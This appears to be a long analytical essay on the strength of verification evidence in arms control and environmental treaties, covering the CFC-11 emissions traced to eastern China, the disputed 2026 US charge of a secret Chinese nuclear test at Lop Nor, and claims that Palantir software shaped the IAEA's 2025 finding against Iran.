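The 1987 Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals that destroy it. One of them is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Members had agreed to end its production by 2010. Emissions should then have kept falling as old foam slowly released its remaining CFC-11, but scientists found that global emissions had begun to rise in 2013.

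Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan could help to locate the source, because winds sometimes carry polluted air from China to them. A reading at one of them can be written as:

y = b + H₁x₁ + H₂x₂ + …

Here y is the measured concentration, b is the background level in clean air, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the emissions from each region. Each H is how much one unit of emissions from that region would raise the reading, given the winds at the time. Scientists calculate the H values with weather models, then find the emissions that best fit many readings taken under different winds.

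The allegation about CFC-11 emissions from eastern China came from scientists publishing in a journal, not from a rival government. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) estimated that the region's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, names Shandong and Hebei provinces as the main sources. The researchers thought the likely cause was new production, which would be contrary to the treaty.

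The weather models accounted for the possibility that a change in the winds had brought more polluted air to the stations. Old foam was another possible explanation, since demolishing buildings can release CFC-11 that factories made legally decades ago. The readings alone could not distinguish old foam from new production with certainty, but other evidence helped. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam manufacturers were still using the chemical. Chinese authorities had also found and closed some illegal production facilities. The evidence about the foam makers and the air measurements at Gosan came from separate sources, unlike the refugees' stories and samples.

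The strongest test came later, when *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) estimated that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their level before the rise. Old foam leaks for decades, and a government can't order it to stop, so a fall this fast fits illegal production that ended after public exposure and enforcement much better than it fits leaking foam. It does not prove which closure or inspection caused the fall.

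*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* applied similar modelling to a related gas, with a less clear result. Its best estimate was that eastern China accounted for about a third of the global increase, but the uncertainty was so large that the region might have caused all of it or none. An accusation based on that estimate would have been premature, even though the technique was sound.

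Even for CFC-11, the findings were incomplete. The study could not identify the factories or the industry responsible, or show whether officials had known about the factories, and it left much of the global rise unexplained. The Conversation (2019) noted gaps in the monitoring network, and Gosan receives little air from western China. More stations nearer the sources would help. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, a study of another ozone-depleting chemical, used two sites inside China that were more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from several eastern provinces.

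### What separated good evidence from bad

| | Physical specificity | Independent laboratories or analysts | Published methods | Access to the site | Did the accuser look for rival explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain | Low: toxins can occur naturally | Could not reproduce the toxin findings | Incomplete, especially on controls | None | Not seriously |
| Iraq | Low: trucks have many uses | UN inspectors had doubts | Selected images only | Yes, but war cut inspections short | Not enough |
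| Iran | High for enrichment, low for where it happened | Yes | Summaries | Yes, and to parts from Pakistan | The IAEA did |
| North Korea | High for the date of separation, low for the amount | Yes | Summaries | To the plant but not the waste sites | The IAEA did |
| CFC-11 | High for the chemical and region, low for the factory | Yes | In full | Not needed | Yes |

A specific signal was useful only for the question it could answer. Americium dating could show how old plutonium was but not how much there was, and a uranium particle could show that someone had enriched uranium but not who. In both cases the IAEA limited its formal findings to what it could support. In the yellow rain affair, American officials went beyond their evidence when they inferred a Soviet weapon from a toxin reading. A machine-learning anomaly score is less specific than any of these signals.

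Neither access to the site nor publication of the methods neatly separates the evidence that held from the evidence that misled. The scientists who traced CFC-11 to China did not need to enter a factory there, because the gas blew across the border. UN inspectors were inside Iraq when Powell spoke, but the governments that went to war did not wait for them to finish. The IAEA released only summaries of its North Korean results, though it gave North Korea the details and several months to answer them.

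The clearest difference between evidence that held and evidence that misled was whether the accuser tested rival explanations and let other laboratories or analysts check the result before making the charge. The scientists did this for CFC-11, and the IAEA did it in Iran and North Korea. In the yellow rain affair, outside checks came after Haig's speech, when officials had a reputation to defend. The pattern is plausible, but with five cases it could partly be hindsight, since an investigation looks careless once its charge has collapsed. The dispute over Soviet test yields fits the pattern less well, because American officials had seismologists' advice about the bias and still applied too small a correction.

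In August 1998, the United States again acted without an outside check of its evidence when it destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. Officials said the factory had made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Tucker notes that the physical evidence they disclosed was one secretly collected soil sample, with no control samples and no confirmation by laboratories in neutral countries.

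Supporters of an early accusation can argue that people die while the evidence is being checked. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that waiting for incontrovertible proof of toxin warfare would have endangered thousands of people, and that "the world is not a courtroom". Tucker accepts that governments may sometimes have to act on incomplete evidence, provided the remaining doubt comes from the limits of sound methods and not from careless work. The most important check for yellow rain would have taken very little time, because American investigators had held samples since 1979 and needed only a microscope to find the pollen.

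## What can be claimed from a seismic signal near the limit of detection?

In 1997 and 2026, American officials suspected a secret nuclear test because of a very small seismic event in the region of a known test site. Further analysis cleared Russia in the 1997 case. The 2026 case, against China, is unresolved. To prove a secret nuclear test, an accuser has to show that the event was an explosion and that the explosion was nuclear. A weak seismic signal is much better evidence that an explosion occurred than that it was nuclear.

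### The false alarm of 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. US officials first treated it as a possible Russian test. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, notes that experts still cite it as a case of the CIA mistaking an earthquake for a nuclear explosion.

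Seismologists changed that assessment after locating the event more accurately and comparing the sizes of different kinds of seismic wave. They used arrival times at different stations to place the event under the Kara Sea, outside the test site. Russia would have needed to prepare a test beneath the seabed without anyone noticing, which was far less plausible than a test in an existing tunnel. The wave sizes were also more like those of an earthquake than those of past explosions at Novaya Zemlya. The two results supported each other well because an error in the location would not have changed the relative sizes of the waves.

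### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions. This produces strong P waves, which compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and reach a station first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault. This produces strong S waves, which move the ground from side to side and arrive later. Seismologists compare the two:

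R = A_P / A_S

Here A_P and A_S are the amplitudes of the P and S waves. A high ratio of A_P to A_S suggests an explosion. In *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, Dengler (2026) recalls putting two seismograms on the final exam of an introductory course and finding that most students could tell which one showed the explosion.

The comparison also works well for moderate events near the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, in Xinjiang. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) used recordings from across central Asia and found that a magnitude 4.8 event there resembled earlier earthquakes in the region more than past nuclear tests. The event in the American charge against China was two magnitude units smaller, so it shook the ground roughly a hundredth as much.

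### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means firing a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. The 2019 US compliance report had expressed only "concerns".

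The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave details that seismologists could check. According to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), he gave the time as 09:18 GMT, the station as PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, and the magnitude as 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He thought the signal did not fit an earthquake or mine blasting, in which engineers usually set off many charges in rapid sequence.

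The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its stations had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It said its network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these two were far below that level. It could not assess their cause "with confidence" from these data alone.

Osugi writes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) that it is unclear why the organisation mentioned the two events only in its second statement. The statements are compatible, because a network can detect a tremor without being able to identify it as a test. But readers could easily take the first statement as clearing China, even though the network could not have identified a test this small.

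The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR also found the signal. It reported P waves that were strong relative to the S waves, which can indicate an explosion, but warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded the event. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the evidence was not strong or conclusive (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

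China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume nuclear testing, as President Trump had announced the previous October it would. On 23 February, Yeaw described the event in Geneva as a "probable explosion", according to the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP (2026). This describes the seismic evidence more carefully than DiNanno's statement that China had conducted a nuclear test.

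### One station and a few old tests

An earthquake sends stronger S waves in some directions than in others, depending on how the fault lies. One station may therefore record weak S waves, and so a high ratio of P to S waves, while stations elsewhere record strong S waves. Suppose that 90 per cent of small explosions and 20 per cent of small earthquakes produce a high ratio at any one station. A high ratio then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and would raise a 10 per cent chance of an explosion to 33 per cent. If four stations in different directions all recorded high ratios, and their errors were independent, the probability would rise to 98 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much less an analyst can conclude from a single station.

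If the P wave is twice as large as the background noise and no S wave is visible, an analyst knows only that the S wave was smaller than the noise. The ratio of P to S amplitude is then at least about 2, but the analyst can't tell whether it was 2 or 20.

The event's location is uncertain for the same reason. A station like Makanchi can estimate a signal's direction from tiny differences in its arrival time at neighbouring sensors, and its distance from the time between the arrivals of the P and S waves. At about 725 kilometres, an error of 5 degrees in direction moves the estimated location by more than 60 kilometres. The CTBTO's coordinates for its two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, places the source beneath the test site, which is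 more precise than the published data allow. Relocation helped to clear Russia in 1997, but it can neither clear nor incriminate China without recordings from more stations.

A classifier would also need examples of small explosions at Lop Nor. According to Dengler, China's ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Even the smallest would have produced waves roughly 140 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event. An analyst relying on those tests would have to assume that the ratio stays the same for much smaller explosions.

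*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence*, a study of a small event in North Korea on 12 May 2010, gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It found that the measures used to recognise explosions depend on magnitude and noise and vary from station to station, and it recommended classifying events separately at each station. The study classified the 2010 event as an explosion, and attributed it to a nuclear test partly because researchers had also reported radioactive traces and low-frequency sound. Other seismologists have concluded that the event was an earthquake.

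American officials could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many of the small earthquakes that the Makanchi station recorded from the Lop Nor region had a ratio as high as the disputed event's. This would give a false-positive rate for the right station, region and size, though not the sensitivity.

### How decoupling changes the argument

In an ordinary underground test, the explosion pushes directly on the surrounding rock. In a large cavity, much of its energy goes into heating and compressing the air, so less of it reaches the rock as seismic waves. Seismologists express the effect as a decoupling factor, the number by which the apparent yield must be multiplied to get the real one:

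real yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

A 2012 National Academies report, which Liang cites, puts the highest decoupling factor on record at 70, from a test in a salt dome, and the expected factor in other rock at 20 to 40. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other types of rock.

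According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes if the source was an ordinary explosion. Yeaw put the yield at about 10 tons for a nuclear explosion in hard rock. If the explosion was decoupled, the real yield would be much larger.

| Apparent yield | Factor of 20 | Factor of 40 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 60 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
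| 15 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

Yeaw accepted that the yield was "impossible to tell" from the seismic reading. But he also said that the graphs made it "pretty obvious" that the event was supercritical, meaning that it involved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. A chemical explosion, which the treaty does not ban, pushes on the rock in much the same way. In remarks quoted by Ford (2026) in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Yeaw equated the 10-ton nuclear estimate with 5 tons of conventional explosive.

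On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect decoupled nuclear tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*). Chemical explosives can be used for this because their seismic signals resemble those of nuclear explosions. The experiment may help with future cases, but the same resemblance means that a seismic signal alone cannot prove that a blast was nuclear.

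SWP argues that the yield points to a nuclear test. If the explosion was decoupled, an apparent yield of 10 tons would mean an actual yield of 200 to 400 tons, more than that of the chemical explosions used in permitted weapons experiments. The argument is circular if the main reason to assume decoupling is that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the estimate stays near 10 tons, which a chemical explosion could easily produce.

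The second event, 12 seconds after the first, is also ambiguous. SWP interprets it as the cavity collapsing after the explosion. This is possible even though the CTBTO located the two events 60 kilometres apart, because the locations are so uncertain. But small earthquakes can also follow one another within seconds. A collapse pulls rock inward, while an explosion pushes it outward, so the first movement of the ground could in principle help to distinguish them. With signals this weak, noise may hide that movement.

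More generally, decoupling makes an accusation harder to support. A cavity that makes an explosion's yield appear 40 times smaller would lower its magnitude by about 1.2, if the slope of 0.75 from the Soviet yield dispute also held for small explosions. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the test would have to be picked out from about 16 times as many earthquakes. And because a decoupled test could produce almost any weak signal, or none, any one such observation gives little support to the claim that a secret test took place.

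### Satellite images and older recordings

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant activity or change and called the imagery inconclusive. China could have used another part of the site or prepared the tunnel before March.

A large cavity should leave some evidence of digging. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that hiding an explosion of about 1,000 tonnes would take a cavity roughly 20 metres in radius. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, a 400-tonne test would need a radius of about 15 metres, and workers would have to remove about 13,000 cubic metres of rock. Images from several earlier years would therefore be more likely to show the digging than two images taken three months apart,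 although they would still show only that someone had dug a large hole.

Kitov also searched the CTBTO's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for events that its normal processing had missed. The method, waveform cross-correlation, slides a recording of a known event along new data to find similar patterns, and can reveal signals too weak for an ordinary detector. Using 76 known events as templates, Kitov found 30 possible events in a wide region around Lop Nor, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, which suggested to Kitov that most came from mines and other industry.

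The study did not single out any of them as the alleged test. It does not discuss the signal at 09:18 because Kitov was working from news reports that gave only the date. The templates seem to date from 2003 or later, so they would not include China's acknowledged nuclear tests. At nearby stations, the method works only if the new event happened within several kilometres of a template, so it could have missed an explosion farther away from one. Analysts have not reviewed the events it found.

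Even somewhat larger events are hard to characterise. The US Geological Survey recorded a magnitude 4.1 event 80 minutes after the disputed signal, about 200 kilometres from the test site and 10 kilometres deep. The CTBTO's bulletin lists what is almost certainly the same event at magnitude 3.87 and depth zero. The 10-kilometre depth, if accurate, would practically rule out a bomb because nobody digs test chambers that deep, but a depth of zero would not rule one out.

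Radioactive gas or particles from fission would be much stronger evidence of a nuclear explosion, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. Kitov says vaporised material can escape through cracks in hard rock, though thick layers of salt may contain it. The lack of a reported detection is therefore weak evidence in China's favour, particularly if nobody was sampling the air close to the site.

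### What the secret evidence might add

Ford, who previously held DiNanno's post, finds the charge highly credible and argues that officials must have had other intelligence. DiNanno had also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and no seismic station could have revealed those plans. Ford's inference is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell how good the intelligence is. When a journalist asked Yeaw about the basis for the finding, he repeated the time, magnitude and station.

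It would help to know whether the United States suspected a test before or after it found the signal. If an intelligence source had said that China would fire a device at Lop Nor at 09:18 on 22 June, a matching signal would be impressive, even from one station. If the source had given only the date, a match would mean much less, because Kitov found 12 possible events in the wider region that day. If analysts had searched years of recordings for the signal most like an explosion, they would probably have found one even if China had conducted no tests in those years.

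The United States could disclose the order of events without describing its source. It could also say whether the intelligence concerned a nuclear device or only some kind of explosion, since seismology cannot support that part of the charge.

### Did machine learning produce the finding?

Neither DiNanno nor Yeaw is on record as saying that machine learning produced the American finding. Yeaw did not mention machine learning in his talk at the Hudson Institute. In Geneva he said that the judgement rested on "comparisons between historic explosions and earthquakes", according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast as Arms Race Fears Mount*. Either a classifier or a seismologist with two recordings can make such comparisons, so his description does not show whether machine learning was used.

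The suggestion that AI played a part comes from Dengler, a retired geology professor who wondered why a signal from 2020 had become news six years later. Machine learning has become better at telling explosions from earthquakes, and her "guess" was that it had helped bring the event back to attention, but she offered no evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez speculate that the government's new confidence may instead come from American experiments with chemical explosives between 2021 and 2023, which may have taught analysts to recognise other signs of a hidden test.

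A classifier would have faced the same shortage of examples as a human analyst. Its developers could have added recordings of small explosions from other countries, but the rock there may carry waves differently, as it did in Nevada. Software could measure the Makanchi signal more consistently than a person, but it could not supply recordings from stations that detected nothing.

### The inspection nobody can request

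An on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty could help settle the dispute, because an international team could look for radioactive traces, disturbed ground and underground cavities. But no state can request one until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by nine more of the 44 states it names, including the United States and China.

An inspection in 2020 would have needed a better location than the public has now. The treaty's protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, so one area could not include both of the CTBTO's estimated locations. By 2026 the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors would have looked for had decayed. Drilling could still recover longer-lived fission products, but inspectors would have to know where to drill.

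The two governments do not need the treaty to exchange data or visits. China could publish recordings from its seismic stations in Xinjiang, which are presumably closer to the source than Makanchi, although other governments would want to check that the recordings were authentic. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited China and Russia to send observers to the Nevada test site, and that both declined. At the Hudson Institute, a journalist asked Yeaw about an experiment like the joint American and Soviet one of 1988. Yeaw replied that future arms control talks might cover nuclear testing and "some means of verification".

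## Did an algorithm shape the 2025 finding against Iran?

The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the country the next day. Within about a week, critics of the finding were writing that software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, had produced it. They said the software ran inside the IAEA's own computer system.

Those who claim that an algorithm shaped the 2025 finding against Iran have produced no evidence for it, and most of the finding can be explained without one. Software may still have influenced which places inspectors examined, and the IAEA has said little about that.

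### The claim and where it came from

Crooke (2025), in *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War*, wrote that the Board's resolution was reportedly based on output from IAEA software, not on information from Israeli or other Western intelligence services. Crooke, a former British intelligence officer, quoted a DD Geopolitics commentary saying that data from Palantir's "Mosaic" platform had "shaped the May 31 report", the Director General's assessment of Iran. In Crooke's account, the platform infers hostile intent from indirect signs such as metadata and behaviour patterns, so it can mistake a correlation for a plot. The journalist Kit Klarenberg argued in The Cradle that any country the IAEA monitors could now face charges based on "manufactured evidence".

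Many of the details come from a May 2018 Bloomberg article, *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump*, which reported that Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for IAEA inspectors. Citing IAEA documents, the article said the tool was at the "analytical core" of a new $50 million platform and mapped links between people, places and nuclear material. Some details changed when later writers repeated them.

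| Claim in 2025 | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| Palantir created Mosaic | Palantir's tool was a central part of an IAEA platform |
| The platform helped cast suspicion on more than 60 Iranian sites | The software helped to plan and justify unscheduled inspections, of which there had been 60 in Iran since 2016 |
| The platform flagged anomalies at Fordow, an enrichment plant | The May 2025 report discusses Fordow mainly because Iran disclosed it late, in 2009 |
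| A negotiator of the 2015 nuclear deal warned about bad data | The warning came from Ali Vaez, an analyst at the International Crisis Group |

The main claim, that Palantir's software shaped the 2025 report, cannot come from an article published seven years earlier. Neither Crooke nor Klarenberg names a witness or document connecting the software with any conclusion in the report. Crooke does mention documents that Iran leaked on 12 June. Iran said they showed the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, sharing the platform's output with Israel. Even if the documents are genuine, they do not show that the finding was based on that output. In October, PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) repeated the claim more cautiously, saying that Palantir had "apparently" played a role.

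The 2018 article did raise a reasonable concern. Israel had just announced that its agents had taken 55,000 files and 183 CDs about nuclear weapons work from Tehran, and several parties wanted the IAEA to check them. Vaez said that even a small amount of false information could set off needless snap inspections. Andreas Persbo, who ran the verification group Vertic, warned that analysts who fed a false assumption into such a system without flagging it would convince themselves "that shadows are real". Both were describing hypothetical problems.

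### What Iranian officials said

Iran's government mainly blamed Israel. IRNA's *Tehran* (2025) carried a joint statement by the Foreign Ministry and Iran's atomic energy organisation, which said fabricated Israeli information had shaped the report. Iran's longer reply to the agency, circulated as IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), said the main assessments were "entirely derived" from Israeli documents and claims. In its answers on the individual sites, Iran complained of forged papers, doubtful photographs and sabotage, but not of software.

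Iran's argument conflicts with Crooke's. If Israel forged the evidence, the documents were false before any program processed them. But Iran's main objection fails if the case came from an algorithm and not from Israeli intelligence. Klarenberg combines the two arguments by suggesting that stolen Iranian files corrupted the software's results. This account is more coherent, but Klarenberg calls it only "highly probable".

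### What MOSAIC is

MOSAIC stands for Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology. According to IAEA (2018), the three-year, €41 million project employed 150 in-house professionals and produced more than 20 applications. Much of this was ordinary office software. According to *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* (Abazi and Coyne, 2018), the project replaced 20-year-old mainframe technology and gave staff new tools for planning inspections, accounting for nuclear material and exchanging data with states. Neither source mentions Palantir in its description of the project.

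The part that best fits Bloomberg's account is the Collaborative Analysis Platform, which lets staff search and compare information from many sources. *Data Fusion at Scale* (Claude, Coyne and Calle, 2017), written by three IAEA staff members, explains that the agency built the platform because the information available to its state evaluation groups was growing exponentially. The agency used to collect tens of thousands of open-source items a year, and by 2018 the figure was 140 million.

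The platform also helps staff look for secret activities. In a conference abstract, Iancu, Wilson and colleagues at the IAEA described how it can be used to find potentially undeclared nuclear work by comparing technical indications with what a state has declared. They reported that analysis had become faster and more comprehensive by several orders of magnitude. The commentators were therefore right that the IAEA has powerful software for finding suspicious patterns, but they did not show that it supplied the evidence against Iran.

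### The evidence at four sites

In November 2024, the Board asked for a full account of the open questions about Iran. The IAEA responded with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), which deals mostly with four places that Iran had never declared.

| Site | Inspections and samples | Images and documents | Iran's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavizan-Shian | Visited in 2004, after Iran had demolished the buildings; no useful samples | Photographs, videos and laboratory data on about 10 kilograms of uranium metal | No nuclear work took place; the Board closed the matter in 2015 |
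| Varamin | Man-made particles of natural uranium, 2020 | Ground photographs matched to satellite images; details of 13 shipping containers | The site made sodium sulphate; the documents are forged; saboteurs probably left the particles |
| Marivan | Particles of depleted uranium, 2020 | Ground photographs matched to satellite images, partly by the shape of the mountains | Staff disposed of old munitions there; foreign mining may have left the particles |
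| Turquzabad | Particles of natural and low-enriched uranium, 2019 | Satellite images of containers moving and of workers scraping the ground | The site stored goods and scrap; saboteurs probably left the particles |

The inquiry into Turquzabad is the easiest to follow. It began with public allegations in September 2018 that Iran was storing nuclear equipment there. The IAEA started monitoring the site with commercial satellite images, but at first it could not confirm the allegations and did not approach Iran. In November the images showed workers scraping and landscaping the ground. The agency asked Iran for an explanation in January 2019, and inspectors took samples in February.

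Iran suggested that scrap from a declared uranium plant at Bandar Abbas had ended up at Turquzabad. The agency found that uranium-rich particles from Turquzabad lacked key impurities common at that plant. It had no explanation of its own for the separate low-enriched particles, some of which contained up to 18 per cent uranium-235. Iran's theory of sabotage led to a dispute over security cameras. Iran said it had installed them only after the site became public, so they could not have filmed earlier intruders. The agency said photographs showed them in place before then, but Iran denied that its media had published any such photographs.

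### The missing uranium

Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory made uranium metal in experiments that Iran did not declare until 2003. Nearly all the uranium came from a single foreign source and contained a distinctive trace of the isotope uranium-236. In 2022 Iran took 302.7 kilograms of metal and waste from these experiments to its conversion plant at Isfahan and dissolved it. Inspectors found a lower share of uranium-236 in the solution than in the laboratory's material, so the solution must also have contained uranium from elsewhere.

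If the other uranium contains no uranium-236, the calculation is simple:

L = T × r / s

Here L is the amount of uranium from the laboratory, T is all the uranium in the tank, r is the share of uranium-236 in the mixture, and s is its share in the laboratory's material. As an invented example, if the tank held 200 kilograms of uranium and r were nine-tenths of s, 180 kilograms would have come from the laboratory. If Iran had declared 200 kilograms from the laboratory, 20 would be missing.

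Iran replied that the tank had contained residue from earlier work. This could explain the extra uranium, but not why the laboratory's waste held less than Iran had declared. The waste had been under IAEA seal since 2003, so Iran argues that nothing could have gone missing, while the agency infers that Iran's declaration was wrong from the start. In 2014 the agency still considered the difference small enough to be measurement error. Dissolving the waste allowed a much better measurement, which showed that the difference was far larger than the uncertainty.

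The agency also found the laboratory's isotopic signature in particles from Turquzabad, which physically connects the two places. Iran said it had received no information about this match. The report says Iran had been told, but only recently, and might need more time to answer.

### Does the finding need an algorithm?

The evidence about the particles, the missing uranium and the demolished buildings does not depend on a model's score. An anomaly detector might have pointed an analyst to the scraped ground at Turquzabad, but anybody can look at the images, and the laboratory results would be the same either way. The Board's resolution also relies heavily on Iran's conduct, which, according to the IAEA text, included sanitising locations and repeatedly failing to give technically credible explanations for the particles.

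Another complaint against Iran required no investigation. Since February 2021, Iran had refused to apply a rule requiring it to give the agency design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear facility. Iran openly said that it had suspended the rule, and the two sides disagreed only about whether it was entitled to do so.

The claims about weapons work are harder for outsiders to check. The report says that technicians at Lavizan-Shian used undeclared uranium to make neutron sources, devices meant to start the chain reaction in a bomb, and that Iran tested some of them in explosions on 15 February and 3 July 2003. It bases this on an evaluation of "all safeguards-relevant information", a category that includes material from other governments, and does not say which document or informant supplied the dates. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive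 Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, a paper urging the Board to censure Iran, say the agency holds Iran's entire nuclear archive. If the dates came from the files Israel took, Iran is right that an enemy supplied important evidence.

The evidence may still be genuine, and some of it passed independent checks. Inspectors at Varamin and Marivan recognised the landscape and buildings from photographs they had received, and their samples contained man-made uranium. A forger could copy a mountain ridge from a real photograph, but somebody would also have had to plant the particles, which is roughly what Iran alleges. To fake the match at Turquzabad, a saboteur would have needed uranium with the same unusual signature as the laboratory's. Inspectors had no samples from Lavizan-Shian, so the case there depends much more on documents.

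Without the disputed documents, the Board would still have had evidence of uranium particles at three undeclared sites and of missing uranium, with no credible explanation from Iran. This is enough to say that the agency lacked assurance about Iran's nuclear material, a ground for action under paragraph 19 of its model agreement, but not to establish that Iran had a coordinated programme that included tests of bomb components.

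Even with the documents, the report's conclusion was mostly about the past. The agency concluded that the undeclared programme had lasted until the early 2000s, and it had no credible indication of a continuing programme of that kind. On 17 June Grossi told CNN that the agency had no evidence of a systematic effort to build a weapon. His statement was consistent with what the Board had read before it voted, though Crooke presents it as a belated refutation of the case for war.

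Grossi's spoken summary was less precise than the report. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, he said that the three sites where inspectors had found particles were part of the old programme. The report's list of sites in that programme has Lavizan-Shian in place of Turquzabad, and it describes Turquzabad as a site used to store leftovers from 2009 to 2018.

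### What Grossi denied

At a press conference in New York on 29 October 2025, Grossi denied that the IAEA blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". The quotation comes from Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-generated summary with a note to check the video. The United Nations' *Press Conference* page has a 37-minute recording, but the extracts in UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025) leave out this answer, so the exact wording is less certain than the date and occasion.

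According to the summary, Grossi said that AI helps to filter and order sources such as scientific publications and industrial data, and that inspectors draw the conclusions. In the extracts, he also "vigorously" rejects an Iranian journalist's suggestion that the report led to war, and says that it contained nothing fundamentally different from earlier reports. The last claim understates what was new, since, as Albright and colleagues note, the agency had never before said that the four sites and the missing uranium were directly connected.

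The denial addresses the commentators' main charge but does not explain how filtering affects what inspectors look at. Public allegations explain the interest in Turquzabad, and Lavizan-Shian had been under suspicion since 2004. For Varamin and Marivan, the report says only that the agency's evaluation of its information raised questions in 2019. An analyst may have found the connection by reading a file, or the Collaborative Analysis Platform may have flagged it.

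The uranium particles found at these sites are physical evidence that software could not have created, but how much they prove depends partly on how the agency chose the sites. If inspectors sample enough scrapyards, they will probably find some contamination with an innocent origin. The report does not include the number of other places inspectors sampled without finding anything. Without naming an informant, the agency could answer much of this criticism by stating when each site first attracted attention, what kind of information was responsible, and whether software had ranked or linked the site.

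### An older quarrel over discretion

Governments were arguing about this issue before machine learning became part of it. The IAEA traditionally planned inspections mainly around the type and amount of nuclear material at each declared facility. This approach was predictable but poor at finding secret plants, as Iraq had shown by 1991. Under the agency's state-level concept, staff consider the state as a whole and weigh everything they know about it, including information from open sources and other governments.

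Russia and several other states objected to this approach in the early 2010s, arguing that the agency's staff had too much discretion, that judgements about a whole country could become political, and that foreign intelligence services could steer inspections by choosing what to pass on. Supporters replied that inspectors who ignored such information would mostly check the places a cheating state had chosen to show them. The agency explained at greater length how it would apply the concept but continued to use all available information.

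By 2018 the two disputes had begun to merge. Abazi and Coyne list tools for safeguards "at the state level" among MOSAIC's products. Bloomberg's article on Palantir quoted the Russian diplomat Vladimir Yermakov as saying that the agency's growing powers were justified only if safeguards remained objective, depoliticised and "clear to the member states". Crooke quotes a June 2025 statement in which Russia's foreign ministry blamed European pressure for the assessment of Iran.

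Both sides have a point about discretion. An analyst who looks harder at one country because of a hunch may leave no record of the reason, whereas software can log every search and ranking. Those logs would make the agency's choices easier to audit, but only if the agency keeps them and lets somebody outside the department examine them. Otherwise, a state that already suspects the inspectors of bias has little reason to trust their software.

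## What should an alarm lead to, including under an agreement on AI?

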